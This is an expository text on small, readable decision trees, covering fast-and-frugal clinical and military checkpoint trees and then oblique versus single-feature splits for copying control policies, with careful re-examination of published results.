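Doctors use some of the smallest readable policies. A bedside tree may have three questions and four leaves, about as few as the simplest trees that Piltaver and colleagues showed to readers. Most patients who arrive with chest pain are not having a heart attack, and those few questions must identify the ones who are. *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians* (Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller, 2026) states that such trees have succeeded in clinical practice. It adds that clinicians often have good reason to resist standard models, which can be opaque and still unable to handle missing information. Published tests of the trees show more mixed results.

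### Questions, exits and missed hazards

In a fast-and-frugal tree, at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision, and every answer to the last question does. A tree with n questions therefore has n + 1 exits, or leaves.

For each question except the last, the designer also chooses whether the worrying answer ends the process with the decision "hazard" or the reassuring answer ends it with the decision "safe". A given order of n questions therefore allows 2^(n−1) arrangements of these exits, which is four for three questions and eight for four.

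Suppose a tree looks for three warning signs. Each sign is present in 80% of hazards (a sensitivity of 0.8) and in 20% of harmless cases (a false-alarm rate of 0.2). The signs are independent within each group, so seeing one does not change the odds of seeing another. The four possible trees perform as follows:

| Exit after question 1 | Exit after question 2 | The tree decides "hazard" if it finds | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
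|---|---|---|---|---|
| hazard | hazard | any of the three signs | 0.992 | 0.488 |
| hazard | safe | sign 1, or both sign 2 and sign 3 | 0.928 | 0.232 |
| safe | hazard | sign 1 and at least one other | 0.768 | 0.072 |
| safe | safe | all three signs | 0.512 | 0.008 |

The any-sign tree misses a hazard only when all three signs are absent, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The tree in the next row catches 0.8 of hazards with its first question. Of the remaining 0.2, it catches those that show both other signs, which adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 and brings its sensitivity to 0.928. The all-signs tree catches a hazard only when all three signs are present, so its sensitivity is 0.8³ = 0.512.

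The any-sign and all-signs trees have the same questions in the same order and the same number of leaves, so a limit on size alone permits either. But out of 1,000 hazards, the any-sign tree misses 8 and the all-signs tree misses 488.

Reordering the questions in the any-sign and all-signs trees changes how soon the tree finishes, but not which cases it classifies as hazards. In the other two trees, the first question matters most. Its sign is enough to raise the alarm in one, and the absence of its sign is enough to rule out an alarm in the other, so a poor first question does more damage than a poor third one.

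### How software chooses the tree

Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, present a free toolbox that builds these trees from data. Its default method works in five steps:

1. For each numerical measurement, try several thresholds (20 by default) and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivity and the share of harmless cases classified correctly. Ignore all other measurements while doing this.
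2. Rank the measurements by balanced accuracy and keep the best four.
3. Build a tree for each of the eight exit arrangements, without changing the order.
4. Remove lower questions that decide fewer than 10% of the cases.
5. Choose the tree with the highest weighted accuracy.

Weighted accuracy lets the user state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

weighted accuracy = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

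In the example with three signs, the two trees with mixed exits tie at 0.848 when w = 0.5. The any-sign tree scores highest once w exceeds 0.8. When hazards are rare, a designer who maximized plain accuracy instead would pick the all-signs tree, which misses nearly half the hazards. With one hazard in 1,000 cases, that tree is right 99.2% of the time and the any-sign tree 51.2%.

Balanced accuracy avoids that mistake, but steps 2 and 4 can still remove protection against an unusual emergency. A sign might never cause a false alarm but appear in only 5% of hazards, all of which the other signs miss. Its balanced accuracy would be (0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of a coin toss, so step 2 would select four more general signs instead. If it entered the tree as a lower question, it would probably decide fewer than 10% of cases, and step 4 would remove it. The user can change both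 settings, or write out a tree in words and have the toolbox score it.

A variant of the method recalculates the thresholds and the ranking for the cases that earlier questions have left undecided. It can find a question that is useless in general but valuable for a subgroup, though it made practically no difference on the ten datasets Phillips and colleagues tried. An older method alternates the exits between "hazard" and "safe", which balances the two kinds of error but gives the designer no way to count a miss as worse than a false alarm.

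### What the coronary care study tested

The best-known medical example comes from a 100-bed hospital in rural Michigan. When a patient arrived with a suspected heart attack, a resident (a physician still in training) had to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. The tree asks:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, one part of the trace of each heartbeat? If so, send the patient to the unit.
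2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, an ordinary bed will do.
3. Is any of five other warning signs present, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, send the patient to the unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

The exits match those of the example tree with a sensitivity of 0.928. The first sign alone is enough for an alarm, and patients without it must have both of the others to trigger one. The third question combines five facts, so a doctor may have to check seven in all, as many as in the scoring instrument that researchers compare with the tree.

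Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, set out to test that instrument, the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, which combines seven yes-or-no findings into a probability of acute heart disease. For a year, the residents had pocket cards with these probabilities every other week. They sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to the unit in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without, so the cards made no detectable difference.

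The share of patients sent to the unit had fallen before the trial began. In 1984 and 1985, physicians on the same service sent 97 of 108 patients (90%) there. Green explained the instrument at a staff conference in late 1987, and in the first half of 1988 the share was 56%. In interviews after the trial, the residents could not recall the probabilities but remembered the factors behind them. Green and Mehr suggested that learning which signs matter had been enough to change admissions, though they could not exclude other explanations.

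The tree appears only in their discussion, as an example of how a resident might decide well without calculating anything. They scored it after the fact and plotted its performance without giving figures. They concluded that it did as well as both the instrument and the residents, and that an even simpler rule did too. That rule counts the warning signs and raises the alarm if there are more than two.

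Published counts allow a rough comparison of the physicians and the instrument. In *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, Green and Smith (1988) applied the instrument to the 108 earlier patients, 24 of whom had heart attacks.

| Who or what decided | Heart attacks sent to the unit | Other patients sent to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, 1984–85 | not reported | at least 73 of 84 (87%) |
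| Instrument on the same patients, alarm at a probability of 50% | 17 of 24 (71%) | 23 of 84 (27%) |
| Residents, trial year 1988–89 | 13 of 15 (87%) | about 35 of 74 (47%) |

The residents caught a larger share of heart attacks than the instrument but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the instrument's cutoff would have increased both its detections and its false alarms. The numbers are small, so a result of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

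Later accounts have made the result sound stronger. Marewski and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, report that the tree had higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than both the physicians and the instrument. Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, write that doctors at the hospital accepted the tree and that it improved on their unaided performance. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, cite the study among those in which such trees were more accurate than physicians and complex models. But the residents in the trial used cards, and Green and Mehr claimed only that the tree performed as well. The tree has a large advantage over physicians when compared with those who sent 90% of patients to the unit. Marewski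 and Gigerenzer explain that behavior as a sensible defense against lawsuits, since doctors are punished more for misses than for false alarms.

Goldman, Jarret and colleagues (1982), in *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, tested another chest-pain tree more conventionally. They built a flow chart with nine clinical factors from 482 patients at one hospital and tried it on 468 patients at another. It did as well as the physicians. Combining the chart with the physicians' judgment caught as many heart attacks as before and lowered the false-alarm rate from 33% to 23%. The chart also picked out 107 patients who might not need intensive care, but 5% of them were having heart attacks. Goldman and colleagues said the protocol needed more testing before routine use.

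The protocol's good predictions did not lead to better decisions when physicians later received its advice in practice. *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen's editorial published alongside Green and Mehr's article, cites a study that found no significant change in admissions, costs or length of stay. A control tree avoids this obstacle because it acts directly, but that also removes the physician who might overrule it.

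### When less information can predict better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can predict as well as a complex one, or better, because it leaves out information. *Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) discusses a three-question tree for heart attack patients. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5. The tree does not use the patient's exact age, and it may stop before using the other facts.

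Small trees can have a statistical advantage because they have less to estimate than complex rules. Part of a rule's prediction error is bias, which remains even with unlimited data because the rule's form is too simple. Another part is variance, which arises because a different sample of patients would have produced a different rule. A small tree usually has more bias and less variance than a complex rule, so it benefits most when there are few cases to learn from.

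*Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) compares small trees with a method that looks up all earlier patients who had exactly the same findings. In 11 medical datasets, the small trees generally predicted new cases better. No method can beat the lookup on patients already in its data, but it can have few or no matches for a new patient. Ten yes-or-no findings allow 1,024 combinations, so 500 patients average less than half a patient per combination. A tree with three questions divides the same 500 patients among four leaves, an average of 125 per leaf.

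The advantage is smaller against models that people would really use. Keller and Katsikopoulos review a comparison on 30 datasets in which the best standard model beat the best small tree by 82% to 78% when 85% of the data were available for training, and by 76% to 75% when only 15% were. In another study, of choices between two options, simple rules outperformed a standard statistical method when they had only 3% to 15% of the data to learn from.

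Phillips and colleagues tested their trees on ten datasets. They randomly split each dataset in half for training and testing, and repeated this 100 times. The small trees used 1.76 findings per case on average. Their mean balanced accuracy was 0.83, the same as random forests and one form of regression, and slightly above the 0.80 of ordinary decision trees. Support vector machines, a more complex type of classifier, averaged 0.86, but only on eight datasets, because they crashed on the other two. The small trees averaged 0.85 on those eight, about one percentage point lower.

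This is good evidence that very small trees can handle ordinary classification. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because even the rarest condition in those datasets affected 10% of cases. Phillips and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold when misses and false alarms have different weights. On the largest dataset, with 17,895 cases, the small trees scored 0.96 while most other methods reached 0.99, which means the small trees had about four times as much error.

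In *Augmenting Decision Competence in Healthcare Using AI-based Cognitive Models*, Keller, Jenny and colleagues (2020) studied deaths after surgery, which are closer to the rare events that matter in control. Of the patients in their 130,238 records, only 0.1%, about 130 people, had died. They fitted models to records from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on records from 2011. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings, scored 0.98, and a tree with three questions scored 0.91.

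Part of that gap arises because a tree with four leaves can assign only four levels of risk, so it gives many pairs of patients the same score. Still, with plenty of records and a rare outcome, the small tree did clearly worse. The data also excluded everyone who had been in intensive care, which removed many of the patients doctors had already recognized as being in danger.

Small trees do badly when many weak signs predict the outcome well only in combination. Phillips and colleagues give the example of ten equally weighted signs that are each poor predictors but whose sum is a good one. If a few signs have most of the weight, a small tree can use those and ignore the rest. A designer can find out which case applies by also fitting a larger model and comparing how the two perform on hazards.

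### Emergencies that no question covers

Averages over patients also hide failures confined to one kind of patient. Of the 24 heart attacks that Green and Smith studied, seven had low scores on the instrument. Two of these were silent (painless) heart attacks in people with diabetes, one of whom went into shock and died. The three-question coronary care tree would send such a patient to an ordinary bed at the second question unless the electrocardiogram had already shown an ST change. The residents' pocket cards carried a warning that people with diabetes may have few or none of the listed signs, but the tree has no such warning.

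A simple repair would be to add the question "Does the patient have diabetes?" and send patients who do to the unit. Nine of the 108 patients had a recorded diagnosis of diabetes. If these nine included the two with silent heart attacks, the question would have caught both, with at most seven extra false alarms. But it would have to come before the question about chest pain, because patients without pain leave the tree there. Patients who leave through any "safe" exit high in a tree skip the later questions, so a reviewer should check which emergencies can leave that way.

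Such cases also lower the sensitivity calculated for three independent signs. If 5% of hazards show none of the signs, the sensitivity of the any-sign tree falls from 0.992 to 0.95 × 0.992 = 0.942, and more questions about similar signs can't raise it above 0.95. The designer needs a different kind of question, but may not realize this if the sample contains no such case. A type that makes up 5% of heart attacks would be absent from a sample of 15 heart attacks 46% of the time, since 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46.

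Clear questions don't guarantee that users will recognize the emergency either. Pereira, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *Is the fetus fit for labor?*, asked eight experienced obstetricians to judge 36 recordings of fetal heart rate, once with a fast-and-frugal tree and once with a standard classification table. Agreement that a recording was unsuitable for a certain type of monitoring rose from 47% with the table to 60% with the tree. Of the 17 births with bad outcomes, at least half the experts chose to intervene in eight when using the tree and six when using the table, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts saw only the start of each recording, so some of the danger may not have been visible yet. The researchers deliberately chose difficult recordings, and the eight experts were also co-authors of the study. The researchers note that the tree still needs testing with less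 experienced staff and in real deliveries.

Some trees are built from even less data. Martignon and colleagues describe one that doctors in the German city of Tübingen used during the Covid pandemic to decide who needed a hospital bed. It was based on the doctors' statements about signs such as low oxygen saturation and low blood pressure. This is reasonable in a new epidemic, when there are no records to learn from, but the tree's sensitivity remains unknown until someone follows up the patients who were sent home.

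### A tree for military checkpoints

Keller and Katsikopoulos built a tree for soldiers who have to decide whether an approaching vehicle is a suicide attack. They drew on military literature and interviews with experienced personnel, and finished the tree before they obtained any incident reports. It has three questions:

1. Does the vehicle have more than one occupant? If so, treat it as nonhostile.
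2. Does the driver comply with signals to slow down or stop? If not, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. Are there other signs of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat it as hostile, and otherwise as nonhostile.

The exits match those of the example tree with a sensitivity of 0.768 and a false-alarm rate of 0.072. The designers put a "safe" exit first to spare civilians, because the experts agreed that attackers would not waste two people on one car.

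Keller and Katsikopoulos then applied the tree to reports of 1,053 incidents in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009 in which the vehicle turned out to be harmless. The tree would have classified 78 of them as hostile, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. Soldiers had injured or killed 204 civilians in these incidents, and the researchers conclude that the tree would have reduced that number to 78.

This recalculated figure assumes one casualty for every vehicle classified as hostile and none for the rest. Both assumptions are uncertain. A soldier might stop a "hostile" vehicle without hurting anyone, and 35 of the 204 casualties occurred in incidents that never went beyond warning shots, which the researchers would still allow against "nonhostile" vehicles. The improvement is also uneven. The tree would have prevented all 183 casualties from vehicles with several occupants, but casualties among single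 drivers who did not comply would have risen from 10 to 74.

The reports can't show how many attacks the tree would catch. They include seven successful suicide attacks, each with a single attacker, but don't record whether the driver complied or showed other signs. Even if the tree had caught all seven, its true miss rate could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. Attackers could also learn the rule and put two people in the car, and the first question would then let them through, whatever else the soldier noticed. Keller and Katsikopoulos raise this possibility and suggest adapting the tree when it happens, which means after at least one attack has succeeded.

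### From single cases to control

The lesson about exits applies directly to the car that must brake when its gap d is at most three times its closing speed v. A designer could use these questions:

1. Is the gap at most 15 m? If so, brake.
2. Is the closing speed at most 5 m/s? If so, cruise.
3. Is the gap at most 60 m? If so, brake, and otherwise cruise.

This tree brakes everywhere it should. At 5 m/s or less, the car needs to brake only within 15 m, which the first question already covers, and at the top speed of 20 m/s it needs to brake within 60 m. The tree brakes unnecessarily in 27% of the harmless part of the chart of gaps and speeds, compared with 43% for the two-leaf tree that brakes whenever the gap is at most 60 m. If only the first exit is reversed, so that a gap of more than 15 m leads straight to "cruise", the tree still has three questions and four leaves, but it brakes in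 only 37.5% of the region where it should.

The clinical error rates are harder to apply to control trees, because a control tree decides again at every step, in a state that its previous action helped to produce. When a clinical tree sends a patient to the wrong bed, the mistake has little effect on the next patient's symptoms, apart from crowding in the unit. The checkpoint is partly like a control problem, because the driver's compliance is a response to the soldier's signal.

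False alarms add up when a tree controls a vehicle. On a harmless trip of 500 steps, a false-alarm rate of 0.008 means four unnecessary brakings on average, and a rate of 0.488 means 244. Each one may create a new danger, for example if a truck is close behind. In medicine, sending a patient to the coronary care unit is expensive and carries some risk of infection, but it is usually the cautious choice when the diagnosis is uncertain. A controller may have no action that is cautious in every state, in which case a tree that raises the alarm at any sign of danger is not necessarily safer.

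Repeated decisions can also give the tree another chance to detect a hazard it has missed. However, its action cannot change until the answers to its questions change, and by then it may be too late to brake. The share of hazardous states that a tree detects therefore does not determine how many emergencies end in a crash. Suppose every emergency lasts ten steps. A tree with a sensitivity of 0.8 might detect four out of five emergencies from the first step and miss the fifth completely. Another tree with the same sensitivity might brake two steps late in every emergency, and crash every time if those two steps were needed.

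The argument for ignoring information is also weaker in control. A hospital may have only 15 heart attacks to learn from, while a teacher policy in a simulator can label millions of states. That much data reduces variance, which removes much of a larger tree's disadvantage, but it doesn't reduce the bias of a tree that is too simple. The argument still applies where emergencies are rare even in the simulator's log, or where no simulator exists and an expert has to write the questions.

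## Splits on one feature or on several

Each question in the car's three-question tree tests either the gap or the closing speed, but the danger depends on both. A gap of 30 m is ample at 5 m/s and too short at 15 m/s. Because the tree tests the two separately, it often brakes needlessly. The oblique split d − 3v ≤ 0 avoids this problem with two leaves, while a tree with only axis-aligned splits needs more leaves to be accurate.

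### The staircase

Axis-aligned splits divide the chart of gaps and speeds into rectangles, so the tree can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. Suppose the designer divides the closing speed into k bands of equal width and gives each band its own gap threshold. Separating the bands takes k − 1 tests and checking the gap takes one more per band, for a total of 2k − 1 tests and 2k leaves. No tree with axis-aligned splits can produce the same staircase with fewer leaves, because the staircase's edges lie on 2k − 1 different lines and each test provides only one.

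If the tree may never miss a state that calls for braking, each band needs the threshold that suits its highest speed. With two bands, the car brakes within 30 m at speeds up to 10 m/s and within 60 m above that. In general, a band is 20/k m/s wide and the boundary rises by 60/k m across it, so the needless braking in one band fills a triangle with an area of

½ × (20/k) × (60/k) = 600/k².

The k triangles together have an area of 600/k. The whole chart has an area of 100 × 20 = 2,000, so the tree brakes needlessly in 30/k percent of it. Unequal bands make the needless-braking area larger. Reducing it to 1% of the chart takes 30 bands, or 60 leaves.

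A training method that only maximizes accuracy would set each band's threshold lower, at the height of the boundary in the middle of the band. Each band then has two small triangles of error, one of needless braking and one of missed braking, each a quarter the size of the original triangle. This halves the total error to 15%/k, but half of that error is missed braking.

| Speed bands | Leaves | Needless braking if the tree may miss nothing | Missed braking if thresholds are set for accuracy |
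|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30% of the chart | 7.5% of the chart |
| 2 | 4 | 15% | 3.75% |
| 10 | 20 | 3% | 0.75% |
| 30 | 60 | 1% | 0.25% |

The two-leaf tree in the last column misses a quarter of the region where the car should brake. More bands shrink the missed area but don't shorten the worst delay. With either two bands or 30, a car at the top speed of the slowest band starts braking 1.5 seconds before a collision instead of three. The delay matters less with 30 bands because that car is moving at only 0.67 m/s.

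These figures count every point on the chart equally. A log of ordinary driving contains hardly any states near the boundary, so a tree fitted to one can place its thresholds much less accurately than this.

### More features and curved boundaries

The staircase grows quickly when the safe gap also depends on other measurements, such as the slope of the road and how wet it is. Suppose there are n features, all of which affect the boundary, and the designer cuts each one except the gap into m bands. This produces m^(n−1) columns, and each column needs its own gap threshold and two leaves. If the other features together still move the boundary by 60 m between their extremes, the tree that never misses brakes needlessly in 30%/m of the state space, as before. Holding this to 1% takes:

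| Features | Columns | Leaves with axis-aligned splits | Leaves with one oblique split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,800 | 2 |
| 4 | 27,000 | 54,000 | 2 |

The counts are approximate because some columns may lie entirely on one side of the boundary and can merge with their neighbors. Features that don't affect the boundary don't add to the counts.

Real boundaries often curve. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a more realistic rule might be to brake when d ≤ 0.15v², which again gives 60 m at 20 m/s. No single straight line matches this rule, but the designer can approximate it by joining points on the curve with k straight segments of equal width. The needless braking then covers only 10%/k² of the chart, or about 0.6% with four segments. Because the curve bends upward, the tree can check the four lines in turn and brake if the car is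 below any of them, which takes five leaves. A staircase needs 62 leaves to get under 1%.

### How a program finds an oblique split

For an axis-aligned split, a program can try every possibility. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, explain why this fails for oblique ones. With N examples and p features, there are at most N × p different axis-aligned splits. There can be as many as

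2^p × C(N, p)

oblique splits, where C(N, p) is the number of ways to choose p examples out of N. Any p examples determine a flat boundary through all of them, and tilting it slightly can put each of the p examples on either side. For 2,000 examples with ten features, that is 20,000 axis-aligned candidates against about 3 × 10²⁹ oblique ones.

David Heath proved in 1992 that finding the oblique split that misclassifies the fewest examples is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of features, so an exhaustive search may still be practical with two or three. If an oblique split separates the examples perfectly, as the car's rule does, linear programming (a standard optimization technique) can find it efficiently.

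For the rest, Murthy and his coauthors wrote a program called OC1 that looks for a good split without promising the best one:

1. Find the best axis-aligned split by trying them all.
2. Starting from that split, adjust one weight at a time while holding the others fixed, and keep each change that sorts the examples better.
3. When no single adjustment helps, try a few changes in random directions.
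4. Repeat the search from random starting splits, and use the best result only if it beats the axis-aligned split.

In the car example, suppose step 2 is adjusting a in the test d − a·v ≤ 0. Each logged state switches sides when a equals its time to collision, d/v. The program sorts the states by time to collision and tries a value of a between each neighboring pair. The teacher brakes when the time to collision is at most 3 and cruises otherwise, so the best value of a is close to 3.

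It lies close to 3 only if the log contains states near the boundary on both sides. The ten braking states in the car's log all come from one emergency. Many lines with different tilts separate them from the rest equally well, so a program that scores lines by counting correctly sorted examples has no basis for choosing the teacher's line. A line that fits this emergency could be far off at another speed. An oblique split has more numbers to estimate than an axis-aligned one, so it needs more examples. For this reason, OC1 by default tries only axis-aligned splits at nodes with fewer than twice as many examples as features.

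On six real datasets, Murthy and colleagues compared OC1 with a version restricted to axis-aligned splits. The oblique trees were 0.6 to 2 percentage points more accurate, and most were noticeably smaller. They averaged 13 leaves for telling faint stars from galaxies, while the axis-aligned trees averaged 29. For diagnosing breast cancer, the averages were 2.8 and 6.4. Both kinds of tree had about three leaves for classifying irises.

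An oblique tree can also be large because the search failed to find a smaller one. In one artificial dataset with ten features, a single oblique split separated all 2,000 examples, so a tree needed only two leaves. Without random steps, OC1 built trees with 67 leaves on average. With 20 restarts and up to 20 random changes at each dead end, its trees still averaged 14 leaves. It found the two-leaf tree consistently only when the researchers allowed 200 random changes.

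### Ten controllers copied exactly

Comparisons of split types usually mix differences in size with differences in accuracy, because a smaller tree may also be a worse copy of the policy. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem. The tool starts from a table of safe actions for every state of a system, produced by software that guarantees their safety. It keeps splitting until the tree reproduces the table exactly, for rare states as well as common ones, so split types can be compared on tree size alone.

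To find oblique splits, the tool takes each label in turn and trains a linear classifier to separate the states with that label from all the others. It then keeps the classifier that leaves the two sides most uniform. The researchers also ran a modified OC1. For nine of their ten controllers, the trees had these sizes:

| Controller | States in the table | Leaves, axis-aligned | Leaves, best oblique method |
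|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 271 | 127 | 92 |
| Voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 70 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 374 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 1,877 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 4,477 |
| Vehicle | 48,018 | 6,619 | 4,886 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 67 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | unfinished after 3 hours |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | 407,523 |

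The heating controller shrank by a factor of 129, but the other seven controllers for which an oblique method finished shrank by only 11% to 49%. The staircase calculation might lead one to expect much larger reductions because it assumes one long, straight boundary. These tables probably contain many short boundaries between different sets of safe actions, and a slanted line saves few splits on a short boundary.

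The results also depended on the search method. One type of linear classifier produced a cruise-control tree with 543 leaves, more than the axis-aligned tree. OC1 finished within three hours on only six of the ten controllers, while the axis-aligned method finished on all of them. When Ashok and colleagues let the tool choose a single safe action for each state, the heating tree needed four leaves with axis-aligned splits and ten with oblique ones.

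### Nine tasks with continuous actions

The dtControl trees choose from a fixed list of actions. Many controllers instead output a number, such as how hard to push. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for copying such policies into trees whose leaves each hold a linear formula for the action. It cites a method by Dai and colleagues (2022) that extracts oblique trees for the emergency control of power systems but handles only discrete actions.

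ORCAID collects states by running the teacher. To keep the most visited parts of the state space from dominating, it groups the states into clusters, picks clusters with equal probability, adds a little random noise and records the action the teacher would take there. This gives a rare situation more weight, provided it has its own cluster. On a task where a motor swings a pendulum upright, cutting the number of clusters from 15 to 5 lowered a depth-3 tree's return from 92% of the teacher's to 68%.

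At each node, the program draws random boundaries through sampled states and fits a linear formula to the actions on each side. It keeps the boundary with the smallest error and refines it with an evolutionary search if that error is too large. It then merges neighboring leaves that one formula can serve and drops features that hardly matter. Finally, it runs the policy, adds states where the policy differs greatly from the teacher, and trains again.

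The size of an ORCAID policy is the number of nonzero weights in its tests and formulas plus the number of conditions that define its regions. For an ordinary tree, the researchers multiply the number of features by the number of leaves and add the depth of every leaf. A full tree of depth 3 with two features thus has a size of 2 × 8 + 3 × 8 = 40, although it has only eight leaves and seven tests.

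The table also includes Cubist, an older method that uses linear formulas for the actions but tests one feature at a time. Each entry gives the size, then the return as a percentage of the teacher's, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 24; 98% | 49; 97% | 185; 99% |
| Pendulum | 59; 92% | 250; 95% | 1,625; 93% |
| Lunar lander | 316; 90% | 1,161; 88% | 4,099; 39% |
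| Inverted pendulum | 19; 84% | 27; 82% | 848; 85% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 146; 103% | 1,595; 69% | 4,147; 5% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 457; 80% | 4,820; 81% | 3,328; 56% |
| Swimmer | 62; 90% | 2,761; 101% | 2,384; 95% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 720; 89% | 850; 86% | 4,238; 17% |
| Half cheetah (two-legged robot) | 3,215; 78% | 7,500; 85% | 6,032; 47% |

ORCAID produced the smallest policy of the three in every task. Its advantage over ordinary trees comes partly from the formulas in its leaves, and an experiment in the appendix helps separate their effect from that of the oblique splits and the merging of leaves. With constant actions in the leaves, a depth-4 ORCAID policy for the pendulum had a size of 121 and earned 85% of the teacher's return. An ordinary tree needed a size between 200 and 800 to do as well. On the swimmer, ORCAID with constant actions earned 88% at a size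 of 150, and an ordinary tree earned 89% at about 400. On these two tasks, the oblique splits and merging account for a factor of roughly two to seven, compared with the factors of 28 and 38 in the table.

The table also exaggerates some differences because the researchers let each method's policy grow until its error on new data stopped improving. Cubist's swimmer policy has a size of 2,761, but a version with a size of about 200 earned 95%.

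Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured the return over 1,000 episodes and the average squared difference between the policies' actions. Neither measure isolates hazardous states. In the inverted pendulum task, the reward is based on how long the pole stays up, so the 16% shortfall in return means the small policy let the pole fall sooner than the teacher in at least some runs.

The researchers also asked six language models to judge how understandable the policies were. The models answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and then picked a winner. All six preferred ORCAID to the ordinary tree in seven tasks, and they split evenly on the hopper and the half cheetah, where ORCAID's policies were largest. On the pendulum, ORCAID's average score was 4.0 and the ordinary tree's was 1.7.

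This is weak evidence about human readers. Several questions were about whether the policy had too many regions or parameters, so the scores partly repeat the size measure. The prompt always presented ORCAID as "Model A", which would have helped it if the judges favored whichever model came first. The judges also didn't have to work out an action or find a fault, the tasks on which people differed so much in the study by Piltaver and colleagues. The researchers leave a comparison with human judgments to later work.

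### What a slanted split costs

The car's oblique split is easy to read because its weight means something: 3 is the number of seconds before a collision. Learned weights rarely have such a meaning. One of the ORCAID policies for the swimmer, a jointed body that moves through a fluid, divides all states with the test

0.2·(angle of joint 1) + 0.7·(angle of joint 2) + 0.2·(forward speed) − 0.6·(sideways speed) + 0.2·(turning speed of joint 1) > 0.4.

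This split adds angles to speeds. From its largest positive and largest negative weights, the researchers conclude that it picks out moments when the body is folded and moving slowly along the second axis, possibly during the power stroke. This reading is plausible but leaves out three of the five terms, and a safety reviewer can't assume that those terms never decide the outcome.

In a weighted sum, one feature can also cancel a warning from another. Suppose the car should brake at three seconds on a wet road but only at two seconds on a dry one. At 20 m/s, the safe gap is 60 m when wet and 40 m when dry, and a training method with mostly high-speed data might learn

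d − 3v + 20·(1 if the road is dry, otherwise 0) ≤ 0.

The formula is exactly right at 20 m/s. At 5 m/s on a dry road, the car should brake within 10 m, but the formula makes it brake only when d ≤ −5, which never happens. Other features can't override a test such as "gap at most 10 m" if it is at the top of the tree with "brake" as its exit. The reviewer of an oblique test has to try the extreme values of every feature to find such cases.

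Splits on several features also make verification harder. Reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can get into, often stores sets of states as boxes, with one range for each feature. An axis-aligned split cuts a box into two smaller boxes without error. If the split d − 3v ≤ 0 cuts a box with gaps from 40 to 60 m and closing speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, the part where the car cruises is a slanted shape, and the smallest box around it is the original box. A verifier that uses this box includes the case where the car cruises at 40 m and 20 m/s, two seconds before a collision, even though the tree brakes there, so it may report a crash that can't occur.

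The verifier can store slanted shapes exactly, but they may gain edges at every step and slow the calculation. It can also cut the box into many small ones, but then the verifier, rather than the tree, approximates the slanted boundary with a staircase.

### Going back to single features

One way around the problem is to train with weighted sums and simplify them afterward. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) does this with trees that describe how doctors choose tests and treatments. During training, each node uses a weighted sum of a patient's measurements to set the probability of going left or right, which lets the program adjust all the weights gradually. To make the tree readable, *POETREE* then keeps only the largest weight at each node, which leaves a threshold on one feature. A penalty on the weights during training can push most of them toward zero, so that removing them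 changes the tree less.

Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand the policies, and Pace and colleagues report averages of 8.3 out of 10 for POETREE, 9.3 for an ordinary tree and 0.3 for a neural network. POETREE was better than the ordinary tree at predicting which patients would get a brain scan (0.62 against 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). But the ordinary tree also ignored earlier visits, so this comparison is weak evidence about the splits.

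The car example shows how much simplifying a split to one feature can change a policy. Speed has the larger weight in d − 3v ≤ 0, and keeping only that term gives −3v ≤ 0, which is always true, so the car always brakes. If the designer first rescales both features to run from 0 to 1, the weights become 100 for the gap and −60 for the speed. Keeping only the gap then gives d ≤ 0, and the car never brakes before a collision. Replacing the speed in the original rule with its average of 10 m/s gives d ≤ 30, which misses a quarter of the braking region. Marton's term "information loss" fits all three results. A tree simplified in this way needs its own tests, because the original tree's scores no longer apply.

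In their 2024 work on tree programs, Kohler and colleagues compromised between the two kinds of split by adding the difference between every pair of features to the state and then training an ordinary tree. A single test could then check how far the ball is above the paddle. On eight Atari games, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher in six, whereas trees restricted to single features fell far short of it at every size they tried. The differences remain readable as long as both features have the same unit. They help little in the car example because d − v has the wrong slope.

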